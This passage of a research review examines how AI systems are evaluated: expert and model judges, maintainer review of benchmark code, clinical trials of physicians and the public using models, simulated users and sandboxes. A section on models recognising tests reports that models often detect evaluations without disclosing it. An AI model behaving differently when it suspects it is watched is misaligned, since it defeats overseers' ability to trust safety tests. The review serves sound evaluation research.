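where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time for review, *w* is the share of products that are good enough and *H* is the expert's time for the task. *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. A ratio of 90 puts *M* at about 4.5 minutes, and GPT-5's win rate of 39% serves as *w*. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the figure is 1.39.

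By the same formula, trying a model first saves time only if the expected saving, *wH*, exceeds *M* + *R*, which requires a win rate above about 28%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have made the expert slower, even though it produced files 327 times faster than she could. Lijo points out that review time alone limits the gain to 3.6 times, even for a model that never fails. If experts accepted 85% of the products and everything else stayed the same, the gain would be about 2.3 times.

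These estimates may be too low, because an expert would often repair a faulty product instead of starting again and would review faster with practice. The estimates may also be too high, because they leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Nobody in the study worked this way. The researchers combined times and verdicts they had collected separately.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

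Researchers can compare judges directly with an answer key in software, because programs can test code automatically. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each change.

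The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in their standards or change them over time, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the reported problem.

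The size of the adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error margins. But even the raw scores differ widely from the test results, and the gap appears in all three projects.

The models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

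Tests can also reject good code, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this happens because developers write a project's tests to check one particular repair. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of those problems. However, OpenAI had audited only problems that its model often failed.

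### Models as judges

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. They give it the task, the output and usually a rubric, and ask for a score or a preference. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies of this kind and list several known biases. A model may favour the first of two answers, the longer one, the more fluent one, or one from a related model. Researchers can reduce these biases by randomising the order of the answers, hiding their source, controlling for length and repeating the judgment.

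To validate a model judge, researchers have experts rate a sample of the same outputs and then calculate agreement, using kappa for categories or a correlation for scores. They also need to know how well the experts agree with each other. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If there were no ties and each side won half the comparisons, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so these figures would correspond to kappas of roughly 0.31 and 0.42. The grader was built on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. This may be favouritism, but human experts also find strong work harder to tell apart.

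Agreement among models is a poor substitute for this check. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval to study energy use, had a small Gemini model compare the products. It found that three judge models from different companies gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. This suggests that the verdicts don't depend entirely on the choice of judge, but all three models could be biased toward polished formatting.

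Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that many researchers skip validation. Of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, 13 had no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three. Only 13 studies tested their judge for any bias, and one tested for bias by race, gender or social status.

In the studies that compared models' judgments with people's, agreement depended on the task. It was high for structured documents (0.82 to 0.93 on the various scales the studies used) and lower for complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). The low figures may reflect disagreement among people rather than poor judgments by the models. In one project, a panel of models agreed with clinicians at 0.47, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43.

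The reviewers' main concern is errors shared by the judge and the model it judges. If both learned the same outdated dose, the judge will mark it correct. Of the 49 studies, 36 used models from OpenAI's GPT family as judges, and 27 used only those. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, which Li, Akhtar and colleagues assume as a pessimistic value for models from one family, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. They recommend choosing judges from a different family than the model under test.

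### Public preference rankings

Some websites let anyone judge models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, often on the Elo scale. Many voters may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct, particularly if they asked because they didn't know, and may reward confidence, length or flattery instead. A developer can train a model to produce these qualities. The voters are also not a representative sample of users.

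An advantage of such rankings is that voters write their own prompts, which are less artificial than a researcher's and harder to memorise in advance. The person who asked is also the best available judge of a birthday poem or a change of tone in an email. A site can adjust statistically for the length of answers, but it cannot correct for voters who don't know the right answer. A high rank is therefore better evidence that people like a model's answers than that they can rely on them for medical advice.

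### Judging an output without using it

Even with excellent judges, a judgment study measures how good an output looks, not what happens when someone uses it. The Kenyan physicians predicted how likely each piece of advice was to cause harm, but no nurse followed the advice. A real nurse might have caught a wrong dose or misread a correct one. Likewise, METR's maintainers never had to repair the code they approved.

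People's judgments are a poor substitute for known answers when errors are hard to see. If a GDPval grader overlooks a wrong figure in a well-formatted spreadsheet, the model can win the comparison, and the error affects whoever later relies on that figure. Studies of people at work can record these missed errors and the time spent checking. Some clinic trials also use physicians' ratings as an outcome, but those physicians rate the care of real patients, whose recovery the researchers can also follow.

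## What changes when people work with the model in a controlled task?

Researchers have to let people use a model to find out whether it helps them. The most informative experimental simulations have three arms: people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model.

### What each comparison identifies

If researchers randomly assign access to the model, the difference between people with and without it is the effect of access. The size of this effect depends on what else people may use. The difference shows what the model adds to search engines and reference works if the control group has them, or to memory if the control group has nothing.

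Comparing the model alone with people alone shows which does the task better. Comparing the model alone with people who use it shows how much those people improve or worsen the result, but the model's input also changes. Researchers give the model the complete case in a prompt they wrote when it works alone, whereas it receives only what the person types when someone uses it.

A model's score when tested alone also depends on the test format. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They required the model to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five newer models 17 scenarios, both in that format and as ordinary messages from patients, and attributed the failures to the format.

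### Taking good advice and rejecting bad advice

A competent person working with a strong model does not always perform well, because the person has to decide which advice to accept. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded each of these decisions. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA and could change their own. CORA is an assistant based on the model Llama 4 Scout that looks up and cites medical literature.

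Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| Before the physician saw the advice | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and assistant both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the assistant right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The assistant was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all its answers. If they had always known when to follow it, they would have been right in 692 cases, or 94%. They made the right choice 64% to 65% of the time, whether the advice was good or bad. But the assistant was right much more often than it was wrong, so they lost 61 cases by not following good advice and only 17 by following bad advice.

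Physicians who thought that at least one cited source supported the assistant's answer adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% for those who saw no support. When the advice was wrong, only 8 of 23 physicians who saw support kept their own correct answer, compared with 23 of 25 who saw none. The citations may not have caused all of these differences, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

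The study had no control group that simply looked at each question twice. But none of the 44 answers that both had wrong became right, which suggests that a second look alone helped little.

### Members of the public and ten medical scenarios

Unlike the physicians in that study, patients who consult a chatbot have to describe the problem themselves, and they may not know which symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

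Each participant received up to two scenarios and had to choose a course of action and name the relevant medical conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to work with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.

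On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the participants who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

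The transcripts show where the information got lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary details. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

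The second loss, which occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions, was at least as large. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were barely better than random.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models alone and people using them in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, and wrong ones carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. The gap for that choice was about 12 points or more, compared with 60 points for naming conditions.

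Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated users. They told a language model to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it the scenario and let it consult the same three models in 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both higher than for real people. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

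The simulated users' scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 6 to 10 points higher at choosing an action. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. Models' scores on exam questions were poor predictors too. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from a medical licensing benchmark, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

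The three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but the trial can't show whether users would answer those questions fully or follow the advice.

### Two physician trials with GPT-4

Even physicians, who know which facts matter, may gain little from a model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the model awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

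The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, although it ran through the six cases only three times and read each case in full.

It is still unclear why the physicians did not do better with such a strong model. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, but did not test this. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis of the chat logs, in which physicians who pasted in the entire case scored no higher than those who summarised it or ran short searches. This counts against the simplest version of the poor-prompt explanation.

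In the same group's other trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next for patients in five vignettes. Such questions often have several reasonable answers. For example, the best plan for a lump found by chance in a patient's lung depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for a scan. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. Those with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

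GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. The rubric listed everything a panel of experts considered reasonable, so low scores do not mean poor care. However, it gave points for good ideas without deducting any for bad ones, so a physician could score higher by writing more. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. Physicians who used the model could have spent the extra two minutes thinking carefully or reading its long answers.

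### Trials with newer models and other comparisons

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists, up to ten difficult cases and let them name three possible diagnoses for each. Physicians in the assisted group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. Their final answers included the correct diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without the model. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. It is much stronger than GPT-4, though other models have since overtaken it.

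Even with the stronger model, physicians often failed to adopt correct suggestions. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the physician was initially wrong, but the physician corrected only 85 of them. Only one of the 69 answers that were correct at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

The trial also shows why the control group matters. Before seeing any suggestions, the assisted group was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group. They may have put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. Comparing their answers before and after the suggestions would have shown a gain of 32 points, but the gain over the control group was 20.

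*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a task closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

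When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched one of its main suggestions in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestions and in 38.8% if they could not. Doctors and models evidently make some of the same mistakes independently, so only the difference between the two figures might reflect overreliance. With so few cases, that difference could also be due to chance.

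| Trial | Model | What the control group could use | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | Normal resources | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | Normal resources | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | No outside resources | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o | No outside resources | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not reported |

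The gains are larger where the control group had no outside resources. The trials differ in too many other ways to show how much of the difference is due to the choice of control group, but a hospital whose doctors already use reference works should not expect the larger gains. The way people use the model may matter too. In response to the first GPT-4 trial, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 designed to reason through cases with a physician and tested it in *From Tool to Teammate*. Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians scored 85% and 82% in two versions of this arrangement and 75% with conventional resources, while the model alone scored 90%.

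### Consultants and programmers in 2023

Two early experiments outside medicine are still widely cited. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and one had the same model and a short introduction to writing prompts. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "field experimental evidence", but the study was an experimental simulation in the ABC framework because the consultants worked on invented cases.

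About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 did them well. Consultants who used the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than the control group. Graders gave their work about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the control group.

The others advised a company on its brands. The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong without human guidance. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that the spreadsheet pointed to one answer, while clues in the interview notes pointed to another. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. On average, access to the model lowered correctness by 19 percentage points, although it raised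 graders' ratings of the answers' coherence.

The consultants with GPT-4 also finished this case faster, in about 28 minutes instead of 38. Lijo proposes weighing such a saving against the extra errors by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the error rate, which here is 9.2 minutes divided by 0.19, or about 48 minutes. If correcting a wrong recommendation takes more than 48 minutes of somebody's time, as it almost certainly would for advice on a company's strategy, the model added more work than it saved.

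The researchers chose tasks to show both success and failure, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how much consulting work falls into each category. Later models may well solve the brand case, but the dermatology study shows that people still risk accepting a plausible wrong answer.

The other experiment, by Peng and colleagues in 2023, tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on one well-defined programming task. Developers who used it took 56% less time, which makes them about 2.3 times as fast. As Lijo recalls, experienced developers with early-2025 tools later took 19% longer with AI on their own open-source projects, although many people had taken the Copilot result as a forecast for software work in general.

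### What remains artificial

The participants in these studies were real people in an artificial situation, which can make a model look more or less useful than it is.

Assigned tasks probably raise the measured benefit, because they usually come with all the relevant facts. Cusacovich and colleagues also chose their cases for difficulty, which leaves more errors for a model to correct. But assigned tasks can also lower the measured benefit, because people at work can avoid using a model where they know it does poorly. The consultants given the brand case had no experience of where the model did poorly.

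**A lack of personal stakes** probably increases the time saved and lowers the quality of assisted work, because people check less when errors have no consequences for them. Lijo notes that the consultants' results could mean either that they trusted the model too much or that they had little reason to check it. They did have some incentive, since the best 20% earned a commendation to their supervisors that could affect their bonus. Bean's participants were paid £2.25 and were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or might panic, so the lack of real illness could have made the participants' results better or worse.

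**Short exposure** probably lowers the benefit at first, since people have no time to learn what the model does well, but the evidence for this is thin. In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians who already used the model more than once a month gained 5 points and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. The kidney specialists' gains did not clearly depend on how often they used such models. Over several months the effect could reverse if people stop checking the model's answers or lose practice, which an hour-long session can't show.

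**Unfamiliar tools** lower the measured benefit of a model, because the control group works with sources it knows. Some trials avoided this problem by displaying the model's advice automatically, which probably makes the model look more useful than it would in an ordinary chat window. Training does not reliably solve the problem. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. But the consultants who received an introduction to prompts did no better, and possibly worse, on the brand case than those who had only the model.

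The choice of participants could make the model look more or less useful than it is. Volunteers may be unusually keen on AI, although about 40% of those in the kidney trial had never used a language model. People who take part in paid online studies may be good at searching the web, which would improve the control group's results and make the model look less useful. Less skilled participants may also gain more. Consultants with GPT-4 who had scored in the lower half on a preliminary task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half. Some of this difference may be chance, because a person who has one bad result tends to do better next time. If the rest is real, a study that recruits mainly beginners will overstate what experienced staff would gain.

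## Can simulated users and workplaces replace real ones?

Recruiting people for a study takes time and money, and researchers cannot ethically expose them to serious harm. Many researchers therefore use language models in place of people. Some have a simulated user talk to the system under test. Others let an agent act in a sandboxed workplace, an isolated copy of the software, files and accounts it would use in a real job, so that its mistakes harm nobody. A few use a model to predict the result of an experiment on people instead of running the experiment.

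These uses depend on different assumptions. Simulated users have to behave like real users wherever their behaviour affects the result. An agent tested in a sandbox has to act as it would in a real workplace. A model used to predict the results of experiments has to predict correctly how people behave in situations not covered by its training data.

### How a test with a simulated user works

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark by Yao and colleagues, tests customer service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The researcher first writes instructions that give the simulated user a persona and a goal. For example, it may play a man with a certain name and postcode who wants to return an air purifier. The agent cannot see these instructions. It has the shop's policies, along with tools for looking up and changing records in a database.

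The two models then exchange messages. The simulated user makes its request, and the agent asks for details, finds the order and changes the records.

Finally, a program scores the result. As *Lost in Simulation* explains, the database must exactly match the state that the correct actions would have produced, and the agent's messages must contain all the information the task required. The agent gets no partial credit, so it fails the task if it sends a refund to the wrong account.

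### The same tasks with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then repeated the tasks with the same agent and each of 31 models in turn simulating the customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones, so a developer who relied on one of those would have missed about four in ten of the failures.

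The simulated users were easier to deal with. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, one participant answered the agent's request for details with only a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered the same request in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. People were also more likely than simulated users to complain or accuse the agent of something. Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours by matching words and did not test which of them raised the success rate.

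Better models do not reliably make better simulated users, and telling a model to act more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people on the same tasks. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

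The automatic score is a separate problem, because participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. The participants may have been wrong in some cases, since an agent that breaks the shop's rules to please a customer looks successful to that customer, but the benchmark's answer key also has known errors. Ratings by a model can't replace the participants' ratings either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent in the same conversations as much more human-like than the participants did.

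*Lost in Simulation* found that tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The study used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shop tasks. To choose them, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o also playing the user, then picked three tasks at each level, from no successes to five. The average success rate with the simulated user was therefore 50%. With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close, but the results at individual levels differed by about 15 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded three times in five with the simulated user, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

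Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A model can fail a task five times in a row and still have some chance of succeeding. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after five failures is 1/7, or 14%. A rerun with the same simulated user would therefore probably also have scored above zero. This does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the expected rate after three successes in five is 4/7, or 57%.

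The errors also differed between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A test with one simulated user would have produced a single score and hidden the difference.

No fixed correction can therefore turn a simulated success rate into a real one. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, simulated patients did better than real participants and varied less, which supports the same conclusion. The people in all these comparisons were also playing roles. Participants in the τ-bench studies, for example, had no real air purifier to return, so the gap between simulated users and actual customers may be larger or smaller than the published figures.

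Both τ-bench studies also tested only one agent with human participants, so they cannot show whether simulated users would rank agents in the same order as people do. This matters because developers often run tests with simulated users to compare agents.

### Sandboxed workplaces and simulated colleagues

The shop's database in τ-bench is a small sandbox. Larger ones may include a code repository, an email account or a company's internal documents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models as coding assistants within an AI lab.

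A sandbox lets researchers record every action and check what the agent did instead of relying on the agent's report. They can also reset the sandbox and repeat the run with one detail changed. But a sandbox contains only the difficulties its designers thought to include. It may leave out some that arise in a real office, such as a colleague changing her mind halfway through a task or an error surfacing three months later.

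Researchers can add simulated colleagues, but a group of models may not behave like a group of people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), named after the initials of six requirements, reports an audit of 576 studies from 350 papers. The studies used groups of language models to simulate social behaviour such as cooperation or the spread of rumours. The percentages below leave out studies that did not publish enough detail to be judged.

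| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The simulated people differ in background, thinking or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | They respond to one another, not to a summary written by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | They keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompts do not tell them to produce the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
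| Unawareness | They cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with data about real people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. In one study of how beliefs converge when fake news spreads, the prompts told the models to show confirmation bias, so the result partly reflected that instruction. The auditors also repeated five well-known simulations under their own rules and found that the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

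Meeting all six is a demanding standard, so the individual figures are more informative than the total of 14. The figure for realism is the most serious, because nobody can know whether a simulation is accurate without comparing it with people.

A simulated customer in a product test is a simpler case because the researcher is supposed to give it a goal. The principle of minimal control still applies, however. If the prompt tells the customer to be impatient, the test can show how the agent handles impatience but not how many real customers are impatient.

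### Models that recognise a test

To measure unawareness, the auditors gave six recent models each study's instructions and asked what the study was testing. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. A model that can identify a study's purpose when asked may not do so unprompted. If it does, it may produce the textbook result instead of acting out its role.

The agent under test can also recognise that it is in a sandbox and might behave differently there, which weakens any inference from the sandbox to real use.

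There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 and found that it could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the model's behavior. Models may also notice a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. More recently, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

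If an agent does nothing harmful in 1,000 sandbox runs, and all of them are representative of real use, a researcher can be 95% confident that it would cause harm in fewer than about 0.3% of real cases. But if the agent suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and its behaviour in them doesn't predict its behaviour elsewhere, only 40 informative runs are left and the limit rises to about 7%. More runs of the same tests would lower the limit slowly, because only 1 in 25 would be informative.

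This is a worst case. A model may suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. If it also suspects a test during real work, the sandbox is more representative of that work. The 96% is therefore not the share of invalid results. But researchers can't tell from the sandbox alone how much the suspicion matters, so they need some evidence from real use.

### Predicting the results of field experiments

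If models know enough about people, researchers might skip some experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether a model could predict the conclusions of 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals since 2000. One model extracted each experiment's design and conclusions, and wrote two false versions of every conclusion. If the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, one false version was that they increase it and the other was that there is no relationship. Another model then read the design and chose among the three conclusions.

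The best model, GPT-4o, chose correctly for 78% of 1,261 conclusions, compared with 33% for random guessing. But journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, so someone who always ruled out "no relationship" and guessed between the other two options would probably be right about half the time.

Chen and colleagues asked each question 20 times. The model's accuracy was nearly 100% on 71% of the conclusions and close to zero on 18%. Asking again therefore doesn't expose the model's mistakes, because it repeats them. Chen and colleagues say that the model struggles with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their own analysis supports this only weakly. In the version with the best accuracy, the topic of a conclusion and its positive or negative tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, so a researcher would have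 little warning about which predictions to distrust.

Some correct answers may also come from memory. Accuracy was no lower for papers from 2024, after the model's training data ended, but economists often circulate drafts long before publication, so those results may have been in the training data too. The test also covered only the direction of an effect, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know the size of the benefit as well.

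*Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier and much smaller study by the same researchers, compared using GPT-4 as an outside observer with having it play the participants. GPT-4 correctly predicted the conclusions of 15 experiments about 66% of the time as an observer, but was right only 47.9% of the time when it played the participants. A model may therefore be able to predict some of how people behave without being able to act like them.

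### When simulated results count as evidence about people

Researchers often show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it alone in another. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach cannot support a firm conclusion about people. The match carries over only if the model did not see the test material in training and its errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. For instance, a simulated user that is less accurate for one dialect than for another will distort a comparison between speakers of the two, even if its average is right. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's answers were 90% correct, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%.

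They consider two better approaches. One is to simulate many possible studies and then run the most promising ones with people. The conclusions rest on the human studies alone, so the simulation only has to be better than chance at picking which studies to run.

Simulations may not even be reliable enough to screen ideas before a human study. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If 10 of 100 candidate ideas would work with people, a simulation with those rates would select about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. About one in ten of the selected ideas would work, the same share as before the screening. This example is pessimistic, because the two percentages are the highest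 for any model and may not come from the same one. Selecting only the ideas with the largest simulated effects might also work better. But a later human study could identify only the bad ideas that passed the screening, not the good ones that the simulation rejected.

The other approach, statistical calibration, combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. The corrected estimate of an average is

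*H* − λ(*S*₁ − *S*₂)

where *H* is the result with people, *S*₁ is the simulated result on the same cases and *S*₂ is the simulated result on a larger set of cases. The weight λ depends on how informative the simulation is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 64% of 200 tasks with real customers. With simulated customers it succeeds on 76% of those tasks and on 74% of 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 64 − (76 − 74), or 62%. The simulated customers are too easy by 12 points, but this error affects both simulated figures and cancels out. What remains is a sign that the 200 tasks were slightly easier than the rest. If the simulated results were unrelated to the human ones, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 64%.

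This method can work even if the simulation is inaccurate, but the 200 tasks and their customers must come from the same population as the larger set. If the shop's customers are mostly pensioners, volunteers from a website would be unsuitable unless the researcher can adjust for the difference. The model must not have been trained on the sample, and the sample must be large enough to estimate the simulation's error reliably.

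The gains so far are small. In one study, 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas made 10,000 human decisions as informative as 11,275 at most. The benefit depends on the correlation *r* between simulated and human results on individual cases. For estimates of an average, unlimited simulated data multiplies the effective sample size by only 1/(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.35 would add at most about 14%, and doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.71. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so better models may not reach that correlation on every topic.

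### Choosing questions for a simulation

Simulation works best for finding failures. If an agent gives a simulated caller another customer's address, the developer has found a real fault, even if few callers would ask in that way. Developers can also simulate cases that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a patient who describes an overdose or an email with hidden instructions to delete a hospital's records. A simulation can show that the agent may fail in these situations, but not how often they will arise.

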